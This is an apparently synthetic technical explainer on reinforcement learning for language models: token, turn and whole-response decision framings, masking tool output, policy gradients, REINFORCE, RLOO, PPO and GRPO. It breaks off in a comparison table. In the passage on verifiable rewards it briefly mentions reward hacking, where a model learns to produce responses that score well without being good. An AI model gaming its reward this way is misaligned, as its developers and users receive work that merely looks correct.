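# Online reinforcement learning of language models in interactive environments, and its relation to classical reinforcement learning theory

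## Background: a language model as an agent that learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes so that it takes high-scoring actions more often. Researchers worked out most of the theory of reinforcement learning on games, robots and control problems. It is now also a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants.

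In the online form of this training, the model produces its own data. It attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and an optimisation program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The adjusted model then makes the next attempt. The task may be a single mathematics question or a fault in a software project, where the model opens files, runs commands and receives the results before choosing a fix. The system that returns these results is called the environment.

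### Text generation as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For any sequence of tokens, the network computes one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This continues until the draw produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, the factorisation with which the RLHF Book's *Definitions* begins:

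$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before token $t$, and $\theta$ the weights. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and each digit is one token. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9, then "0" a probability of 0.95, then "8" a probability of 0.7, it writes the correct answer, 408, about 60% of the time.

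In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a situation. It is stochastic when more than one action has a nonzero probability. OpenAI's tutorial *Key Concepts in RL* describes the usual neural-network policy for a finite set of actions: the network outputs a logit for each action, a softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and the policy samples an action from them. A language model already has this form, with tokens as its actions, so it can be used as a policy directly. The randomness is useful in training because the same model can give both good and bad answers to one prompt, and it learns from the difference between their scores.

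### State, action, reward and return

The state $s_t$ is the situation in which the policy acts at step $t$. For a language model, it is usually the text so far: the prompt, the model's own output and any replies from the environment. The action $a_t$ is the next token, which is a convenient unit for definitions. Appending that token to the existing text gives the next state (*DéjàQ*, 2026). From the state "17 × 24 = 40", for example, the action "8" leads to "17 × 24 = 408". Many implementations instead treat a whole response as a single action, as Nathan Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning*.

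When a language model acts in an environment, the text it receives is often only a partial view of the situation. For example, whether its repair works can depend on a file it has not opened. The classical term for such a partial view is an observation. By convention, the environment includes everything that the policy cannot change at will, so the scoring procedure lies outside the agent even when the model can read the tests that will grade it.

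The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that scores a step. In the arithmetic example it could be 1 when the finished answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any replies from the environment, and a turn is one full model output followed by one such reply. A single score at the end of the rollout is an outcome reward; a score for an intermediate step is a process reward. The return adds up the rewards from a given step onward:

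$$G_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a control problem that never ends, a factor below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite. Language model rollouts end, and *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe, sets $\gamma = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives a thousand tokens later would count for about 0.00004. When $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward is for the outcome, every token in the rollout has the same return, the final score, whether or not it helped.

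Training aims to find weights that make the expected return over whole rollouts as large as possible:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[G_0\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, and the expectation is over rollouts sampled from the current policy. Changing the weights therefore changes the distribution of rollouts, whereas the training examples in ordinary supervised learning stay fixed.

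### Value, advantage, entropy and divergence

The value of a state is the return to expect from that state onward if the policy continues as it is:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G_t \mid s_t = s\right]$$

The state "17 × 24 = 40" has a value of 0.7, because the model writes "8" next with probability 0.7 and then earns a reward of 1. The prompt alone, before the model has written anything, has a value of about 0.6. These values depend on the policy as well as the text, so the same partial answer would have a higher value under a more accurate model.

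Fixing the next action gives the action value, $Q^\pi(s,a)$: the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, with the policy in charge from then on. The advantage compares this with the policy's average:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Writing "8" has an advantage of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and writing a wrong digit has an advantage of 0 − 0.7 = −0.7. The average advantage in a state, weighted by the probability of each token, is always zero. A correct token that the model was almost certain to write has an advantage close to zero, so the model learns little from it.

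The last two quantities describe the probabilities themselves and involve no reward. Policy entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices in a state:

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

If the three possible last digits have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80, using natural logarithms. It would be 1.10 if the three digits were equally likely, and 0 if one were certain. A policy with almost no entropy keeps producing the same outputs, so it stops generating alternatives it might learn from.

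The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose an update changes the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.61, and the divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.029. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order, so the divergence of the old policy from the new one is 0.033 instead. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence, called a KL penalty, from the reward to keep the trained model near a reference policy, which is commonly the model before reinforcement learning.

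### The training loop

Each cycle starts with a batch of tasks from a prepared pool. The current model produces one or more rollouts for each task, and the scoring procedure gives every rollout a reward. The optimiser estimates advantages from the rewards and shifts the weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable. The updated model then receives the next batch. Common algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they limit the size of an update.

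*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run, which trained the model R1-Zero. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. Over 10,400 updates, the model itself wrote all the answers it was trained on, about 5.3 million.

The R1-Zero run differed slightly from the loop above. To save time, the model wrote 8,192 answers at once, and the software split them into 16 batches for 16 successive updates. By the last update, the policy that had written the answers was 15 updates old. On-policy data are rollouts from exactly the policy that the optimiser is updating, and rollouts from any other policy, including an older version of the same model, are off-policy. Most of R1-Zero's data were therefore slightly off-policy. The training was still online, because the changing model kept supplying new data during the run, whereas offline training uses a data set completed before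 the run began. The RLHF Book notes that researchers who train on preferences often use "on-policy" more loosely, for any text from the same edition of the model, even when training has since changed the weights.

### Demonstrations, preferences and checks

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then have three main ways to shape its behaviour, which differ in where the training signal comes from.

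Imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations. Someone writes a good response to a prompt, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens by minimising

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

While training on demonstrations, the model generates no text of its own and receives no score, so this training never directly corrects the mistakes the model tends to make. DeepSeek's researchers also worried that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model later tries, so they left demonstrations out when training R1-Zero.

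Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the demonstration with a judgement, since people can often recognise a better answer that they would struggle to write. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first supplied demonstrations for an initial round of imitation. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a reward model, a second network that assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to a response, by minimising for each pair

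$$-\log \sigma\left(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\right)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. A lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers the first response. In the last stage the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, and PPO raised the scores that the reward model gave.

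This arrangement is a hybrid of online and offline training, because the responses in the last stage were new but the human judgements behind their scores were mostly older. Ouyang and colleagues note that collecting comparisons and retraining could alternate indefinitely, but most of their comparisons covered outputs of the earlier, supervised models. The reward model therefore had to score text that grew less like its training data as the policy changed. The judgements were also noisy, with contractors agreeing with one another only about 73% of the time.

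A verifiable reward dispenses with the learned judge. *Tulu 3* introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a fixed check scores the response:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The recipe used $\alpha = 10$ and roughly 30,000 prompts. For mathematics, the check compared the final answer with a key. For instructions about form, a small program tested whether the response followed them. In one experiment, adding a reward model's score to the check gave worse results than using the check alone. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without learned reward models, reasoning that during long training a model tends to learn to produce responses that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking.

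Automatic checks are limited because many things people want from a language model have no answer key. A check can also be narrower than the goal, for example when it covers only the last line of a long argument. Developers therefore combine imitation, automatic checks and preference rewards. The final R1 model went through all three in alternating stages, and Microsoft AI (2026) describes reinforcement learning for its model MAI-Thinking-1 that uses task feedback, work with external tools, and human preference and safety signals.

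### From single answers to agents

In March 2022, InstructGPT showed that training on preferences could make up for a large difference in size. The contractors preferred the outputs of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 gave evidence that checks alone could produce large gains in reasoning. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. In April 2025, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to use tools and to decide when to use them. Fortune (2025) reported that both models could browse the web and run code without being specifically asked to.

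Training on tools and environments has since grown to about a million environments, as Lambert (2026) estimates in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, and reinforcement learning now uses more computing power, on balance, than pretraining. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat agentic training as a different kind of problem from preference training. They describe preference training as a single-step decision problem in which the model responds to a prompt, whereas an agent acts repeatedly in an environment that it only partly observes and that its actions change.

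Classical reinforcement learning theory developed around problems of that second kind, but the policies usually started untrained and chose among far fewer actions than there are tokens in a vocabulary. Whether the theory fits language models is therefore partly an empirical question. What does interaction add to training that a fixed data set cannot supply? Which classical concepts carry over to a pretrained model, and which fail or change their meaning? What does this imply for choosing the tasks, rewards and algorithm of a training run?

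## Three ways to describe the decision problem: whole response, token and turn

Classical theory starts from a decision process, which defines the states, actions and rewards. Researchers describe a language model's decision process in three ways, taking the action to be the whole response, a single token or a turn. The whole-response and token descriptions amount to the same problem until something, such as a tool, a web page or a person, replies to the model.

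### A whole response as one action

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a player picks an arm, receives a payout, and the round is over. In a contextual bandit, the player first sees some information that bears on which arm will pay. For a language model, the prompt is the context and every possible response is an arm:

$$\langle \mathcal{X}, \mathcal{Y}, \rho, r \rangle$$

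Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of responses, $\rho$ the distribution from which the software draws prompts, and $r(x,y)$ the reward. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

When the whole response is treated as a single action, the problem is a bandit, with no next state and no later reward to discount. Each possible response is an arm. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives Llama 3's vocabulary as about 128,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{613}$ possible responses of 120 tokens.

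### A token as one action

A Markov decision process (MDP) allows a series of actions. "Markov" means that the current state and action carry all the information that bears on what happens next, so the earlier history adds nothing. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, define the token-level version as

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, f, r, \rho_0 \rangle$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ are the possible texts so far, and the actions $\mathcal{A}$ are tokens. The transition function $f(s,a) = s \mid a$ appends the token to the text, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of prompts. In RLHF, the reward $r(s,a)$ is zero until the token that marks the end of the response, apart from a KL penalty that the software often applies at each token.

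### Why these two descriptions agree

The argument has three steps. First, because $f$ only appends, the prompt and the chosen tokens determine every state along the way. *REBEL* (2024) expresses this by calling the states isomorphic to the sequence of actions: a list of states contains nothing that the list of tokens lacks. Second, the probability of the rollout is the product of the token probabilities, which is exactly the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of the whole response. Third, the only reward arrives at the end and depends on the finished text, so the return is $r(x,y)$. Both descriptions therefore give the same objective, and the same direction for improving the weights, since

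$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The KL penalty does not disturb this, because its token-by-token charges add up to a single quantity for the whole response.

*Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that if RLHF is a bandit problem, an algorithm can treat the complete response as one action and need not model partial ones. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) note that GRPO also gives every token of a response the same credit. They argue that under both assumptions, GRPO's update reduces to a form of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, which makes the tokens of correct answers more probable and those of incorrect answers less probable. In their tests on school mathematics and a number puzzle, this simpler procedure did about as well as GRPO.

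However, the equivalence does not require equal credit, which is a choice of algorithm. One can also describe a maze with fixed walls as a bandit whose arms are complete routes, but it still helps to know which junctions lie near the exit. In the multiplication example, the expected reward rose from 0.6 at the prompt to 0.7 after "40", although the reward came only at the end. Both descriptions have the same objective, but they suggest different ways of assigning credit.

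### What a reply changes

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) contrasts RLHF with the method it introduces, GLAM, which trains a language model inside a text game. In RLHF, the next state is the previous state with the latest token appended, whereas in the game the environment supplies the next state by rules that the model does not know.

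The usual description of such a task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the true state is hidden and the policy sees only observations that depend on it. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, define one for a coding agent. With $P$ for the transition probabilities, the tuple is

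$$\langle \mathcal{Z}, \mathcal{A}, \Omega, P, \mathcal{O}, R, \gamma \rangle$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the hidden states, $\mathcal{A}$ the actions, and $\Omega$ the possible observations. Each action is a complete model output. $P(z' \mid z, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ turns state $z$ into $z'$, and $\mathcal{O}(o \mid z')$ is the probability of then observing $o$. $R(z,a)$ is the reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Since the model does not observe $z_t$, it chooses $a_t$ based on the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The probability of an action is still the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens.

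The probability of a complete rollout of $N$ turns, hidden states included, is now

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(z_0)\,\mathcal{O}(o_0 \mid z_0) \prod_{t=0}^{N-1} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\, \mathcal{O}(o_{t+1} \mid z_{t+1})$$

The first step of the equivalence argument fails here because the prompt and the model's tokens no longer determine the text that follows. The second step also fails, because the product contains factors that the model does not set. The reward can also depend on a state that does not appear in the text. An arm would have to be a plan that specifies what to write after every possible reply, rather than a string, because the model reads the reply to its first command before writing its second.

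### One coding task, described three ways

Suppose an online shop charges for delivery when the basket is empty, and a model has to fix the bug. It opens `basket.py`, opens `shipping.py`, edits one line, runs the tests and submits. Over these five turns it writes 40, 40, 120, 20 and 10 tokens, including some reasoning before each command. The first four commands return 600, 400, 10 and 150 tokens. After the submission, a separate test suite gives a reward of 1 or 0.

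| | Whole response | Token | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The bug report and both files, all in the prompt | The transcript so far | All files and running processes, mostly hidden |
| Action | One complete patch | The next token | Reasoning plus one complete command |
| Observation | None after the prompt | None separate; replies join the transcript | The bug report, then the output of each command |
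| Next state | None | The transcript plus the token and, after a command, the reply | The files and processes as the command leaves them |
| Reward | 1 if the patch passes | 1 on the last token if the repair passes | 1 after submission if the repair passes |
| Decisions | 1 | 230 | 5 |

The whole-response description fits only if someone has already found the right files and put them in the prompt. Developers sometimes do this. Golubev and colleagues cite SWE-RL, an earlier system in which the model writes the complete patch in one pass, and note that this avoids the difficulties of interaction. The token description can include the tool replies, but then its transition is no longer the simple $f$ above, because at four points in the rollout the next state depends on the contents of the container, the isolated copy of the software in which the agent works.

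In practice, training code combines the token and turn descriptions. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) has the environment act once per turn and places each turn's reward on the token that ends the model's output for that turn. But it updates the weights using the probabilities of individual tokens.

### Which tokens receive gradient

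Taking the logarithm of $p_\theta(\tau)$ turns the product into a sum, and only the $\pi_\theta$ terms in that sum contain the weights. The environment's terms vanish on differentiation:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t} \sum_{k} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t,k} \mid h_t, a_{t,<k})$$

where $a_{t,k}$ is token $k$ of turn $t$. In the shop example, the 230 tokens that the model wrote receive gradient and the 1,160 tokens of tool output do not. The software enforces this with a mask, a list that holds 1 for each token the model generated and 0 for every other. The tool output stays in the model's context, as *ReToolSQL* (2026) stresses for database queries, because later commands have to build on it.

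Without the mask, a failed repair would make the contents of `basket.py` less probable, even though the file was accurate and the model did not write it. A successful repair would train the model to recite the file. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on models that answer questions with a search engine. A 7-billion-weight model averaged 43.1% correct over seven question sets when the retrieved passages were masked and 34.3% when they were not. For a 3-billion-weight model, the figures were 30.3% and 26.2%. A similar test in *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller gap, 36.1% against 34.5%. In *Tool-Star* (2025), which combined several tools, training collapsed without the mask.

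Tool output can still be useful as a training target if the software keeps it separate from the reward. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) kept the masked policy update and added an ordinary prediction loss on the terminal's replies. This loss makes the actual reply more probable whether or not the rollout succeeded. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, adding it raised the share that a model with 14 billion parameters solved in one attempt from 5.2% with GRPO alone to 10.8%. The weight on the prediction loss had to be small. The paper chose 0.05, and at 0.2 some runs degenerated into commands whose output was easy to predict and useless.

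Some developers also mask tokens that the model itself wrote. In *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes a short summary of the situation before each action, and the summary receives no gradient in reinforcement learning because nothing checks whether it is right. This deliberately departs from the formula above, which would include those tokens.

### Deterministic tools, human users and hidden reasoning

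A deterministic interactive task can be written as a bandit, but it is not necessarily as simple as one. If every tool gives the same output for the same input, as a calculator does, and the task also fixes the starting files, the model's tokens still determine the whole rollout. REBEL's argument for the bandit form covers this case because it applies to any deterministic MDP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the main appeal of the bandit view as not having to explore how the environment behaves, since it is deterministic. That holds for text generation because we know in advance that each new token is added at the end. Carta and colleagues also define their game with deterministic transitions, but their model has to learn what each command does by acting.

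A human user's reply depends on the model's message and on things the model cannot see, such as what the user wants and how patient they are. *Q-SFT* (2024) handles dialogue by appending both the model's message and the other person's answer to the state. The user's words are then environment tokens and need masking, like tool output. The choice of description affects what the model learns. Suppose a question about the user's needs earns little immediate approval but leads to a much better answer two turns later. A reward over the whole conversation can credit the question for that later answer, but training that scores each response separately does not.

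Hidden reasoning is text that the model writes before a command and that the tool or user never receives. In *SWE-Master* (2026), each action of the coding agent consists of a reasoning trace and a tool call, and only the call affects the files. The model samples both, so both receive gradient. Yang and colleagues also describe systems that do part of their reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words. In these systems, the visible text is not the complete state, and the vector steps have no token probabilities to adjust.

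### When a text history is not a state

A transcript is not the state of the environment, because two agents can have identical transcripts while a file that neither has opened differs between their containers. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, concludes that the same text need not imply the same dynamics. To test an alternative action from the same point in a rollout, the software must therefore restore the container as well as the text.

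The complete history can still serve as a state for choosing actions, since it contains everything the model has seen. In classical theory, an agent can condense the history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state, and provably act optimally on the belief alone. Nobody can compute this belief for a real software repository, so the model uses the transcript instead.

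That justification no longer holds when the software drops part of the transcript. Long tasks can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) describes the policy as acting on a function of the history, which may shorten it, summarise it or retrieve parts of it. Suppose the model made different edits early in two rollouts, and the software has since removed those turns. The remaining text can be identical while the next test run gives different results. The shortened text is then not a Markov state, because the missing turns would have explained the difference.

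A log can also omit something that influenced the action. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin determines the action and every recorded rollout earns a reward of 1. The log is consistent with the first action being better on average and with it being worse, and no method can determine which is true from the log alone. The example requires the actor to know how the coin landed, which a model that samples its action from the recorded text alone does not. The problem therefore applies mainly to logs of people, of other systems, or of models whose full context was not saved.

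### The discount factor

The effect of a discount factor depends on what counts as a step. In the shop example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the final reward of 1 is worth 0.96 at the first action if a step is a turn, and 0.10 if a step is a token written by the model. If the software also counts tool output tokens as steps, the discounted reward falls below one millionth, and the agent loses reward by opening a long file.

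Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training software for language models sets $\gamma = 1$, since rollouts end. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected return is then the probability of success. A lower value would favour shorter rollouts, an effect few researchers have explored. Zhang and colleagues, in their survey of agentic training, define its objective with a discount strictly between 0 and 1, but practice often differs. Jin and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for their search agent. Golubev and colleagues include $\gamma$ in the tuple that defines their decision problem but maximise the plain sum of rewards. They control length separately, with a penalty that grows once a rollout reaches a set number of turns.

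## How reward changes the weights: policy gradients from REINFORCE to GRPO

Training changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$ fastest. Supervised learning finds the direction for its updates by differentiating the loss, but a test suite returns only pass or fail, which has no derivative with respect to the text under test. Policy gradient methods instead differentiate the probability of a rollout and treat its reward as a fixed number.

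### Deriving the policy gradient

Let $R(\tau)$ be the total reward of rollout $\tau$, with $\gamma = 1$. The objective and its gradient are

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau), \qquad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

Nobody can list every possible rollout, so the second sum is useless as it stands. The log-derivative trick turns it into an average, which sampling can estimate. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, it follows that $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, and therefore

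$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

As before, the environment's factors vanish because they do not contain the weights. Here $s_t$ stands for everything in the context before token $a_t$.

The environment determines which rollouts occur and what rewards they receive, but the formula requires neither its transition probabilities nor a derivative of the reward. Running the policy in the environment is enough, because the resulting rollouts are already samples from the right distribution. The environment can therefore be a compiler, a website or a person. A token cannot affect rewards that arrived before it, so $G_t$, the return from that token onward, can replace $R(\tau)$. With a single outcome reward, the two are equal.

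At the state "17 × 24 = 40", the model gave "8" a probability of 0.7 and the other two possible last digits 0.2 and 0.1. For a softmax, the gradient of $\log \pi(a)$ is $1 - \pi(a)$ with respect to the logit of the chosen token $a$ and $-\pi(b)$ with respect to the logit of any other token $b$. When the model writes "8" and earns a reward of 1, the update raises the logit of "8" by 0.3 and lowers the other two by 0.2 and 0.1, all multiplied by the learning rate. When it writes a wrong digit, the reward is 0, so the update doesn't change the logits.

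### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline $b(s)$ fixes this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the standard proof that subtracting it from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

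The only condition on $b$ is that it must not depend on the sampled action. With the state's value of 0.7 as the baseline, writing "8" raises its logit by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and writing a wrong digit raises the logit of "8" by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The average increase is 0.21, the same as without the baseline, but wrong digits now contribute to it.

Baselines matter because each update uses a limited number of samples. Suppose a scorer gave 101 points for a correct answer and 100 for a wrong one. The expected gradient would be the same as with scores of 1 and 0, but each sample would strongly increase the probability of its answer, right or wrong. It would take a great many samples for these increases to cancel out and leave the effect of the one-point difference. Subtracting a baseline of about 100 removes most of this noise. The usual baseline is the value of the state, which makes the multiplier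 an estimate of the advantage.

### REINFORCE and the leave-one-out baseline

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, replaces the expectation with an average over sampled rollouts. The model makes an attempt, the software subtracts a baseline from the return and multiplies the gradient by the result, and the optimiser takes a step. A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards so far, which ignores task difficulty, so a correct answer to an easy question gets the same advantage as one to a very hard question.

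REINFORCE was thought to be too noisy for large action spaces such as a vocabulary. *Back to Basics* argues that this reputation came from models with random or weak starting weights. A pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradient estimates vary less. In the paper's preference-training experiments, a plain policy gradient had a win rate 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. The paper's version of REINFORCE uses the classical update but treats the whole response, rather than each token, as one action.

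REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) improves the baseline by sampling $n$ attempts at the same prompt. The baseline for each attempt is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. For a correct attempt, one of the other seven succeeded, so the baseline is 1/7 and the advantage is 0.86. For a wrong attempt, two of the other seven succeeded, so the baseline is 2/7 and the advantage is −0.29. The proof above applies exactly, because the other attempts do not depend on the tokens of this one.

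RLOO uses a value estimate as a baseline, as classical methods do, but without the learned function that usually provides it. It estimates the value only at the prompt and needs extra samples to do so. It also requires restarting the task from the same point many times, which is trivial for a text prompt but can be difficult in a live environment.

### PPO: several updates from one batch

Generating rollouts is expensive, so it is tempting to take several optimisation steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the data. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to make such reuse safer. It tracks how much the probability of each token has changed since sampling,

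$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\right)\right]$$

At the first step $\rho_t = 1$, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. In later steps, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective for a token that began with a probability of 0.10 stops increasing once that probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. Because of the minimum, clipping only blocks further movement in the direction the advantage favours. If a token has a positive advantage but its probability has dropped to 0.07 as a side effect of other updates, the gradient still pushes the probability back up.

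In the original tests on seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1. Clipping has mattered less for language models. *Back to Basics* found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and that removing it did no harm. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that the fixed ratio also suits a large vocabulary poorly, because it stops a token with probability 0.001 from rising above 0.0012 but lets one at 0.7 rise to 0.84.

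PPO estimates advantages with a critic, a second network $V_\phi(s_t)$ that predicts the return from each partial response. The critic is trained to minimise the squared error between its predictions and estimates of the return. In the simplest case, a token's advantage is the observed return minus the critic's prediction. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation, which also mixes in the critic's predictions for later tokens.

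PPO thus keeps most of the classical components: a learned value function, a separate advantage for each action and a restraint on how fast the policy changes. It drops the requirement that all data come from the current policy and the hard limit on KL divergence that its predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), imposed on each update.

### Why language-model training dropped the critic

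The critic is usually about as large as the policy. Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, counts four models in memory for preference training with PPO: the policy, the critic, the reference policy and the reward model. At 7 billion parameters each, these take up about 56 gigabytes before counting the optimiser's state. An automatic check makes the reward model unnecessary, and a run without a KL penalty needs no reference policy, so the critic then accounts for most of the extra memory.

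A critic is also hard to train. It has to predict from a partial proof whether the finished proof will be correct, and its errors bias the update when the advantages rely on its predictions for later tokens. When *Back to Basics* tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, reward fell steadily as the advantages relied more on such predictions and less on the final score. If a pretrained model already has fairly stable gradients, the critic has less noise to remove, and its bias may outweigh the benefit. *Le Critique* (2026) also notes that methods without a critic often perform better when the critic fits poorly.

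*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that in standard reinforcement learning, by contrast, comparing whole attempts within a group is generally not enough to replace a critic. Dropping the critic therefore seems to depend on a capable starting policy and prompts that can be attempted many times with little compute, conditions that language models often meet.

### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

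*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which takes PPO's clipped objective and replaces the critic with a group of $n$ attempts at the same prompt. Its objective, leaving aside the KL penalty, is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right)\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

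where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but drops both the critic and the separate advantage for each token. It also subtracts the KL penalty directly from the objective, whereas PPO for language models usually subtracts it from the reward.

DeepSeek's first run sampled 64 attempts per question and scored them with a learned reward model rather than an answer key. It updated the policy only once after each round of sampling, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. The update was therefore a plain policy gradient with normalised rewards.

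In the example with two correct attempts out of eight, the mean is 0.25, so the differences from the mean are 0.75 and −0.25. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$, and dividing the differences by it gives about 1.73 and −0.58. Some software divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the standard deviation, which gives 1.62 and −0.54. The table compares the methods, assuming a running average of 0.5 for REINFORCE and, for PPO, a critic that predicts 0.2 at the prompt.

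| Method | Baseline | Two of eight correct: advantage of a correct / wrong attempt | None correct: advantage of each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average over all tasks | 0.50 / −0.50 | −0.50 |
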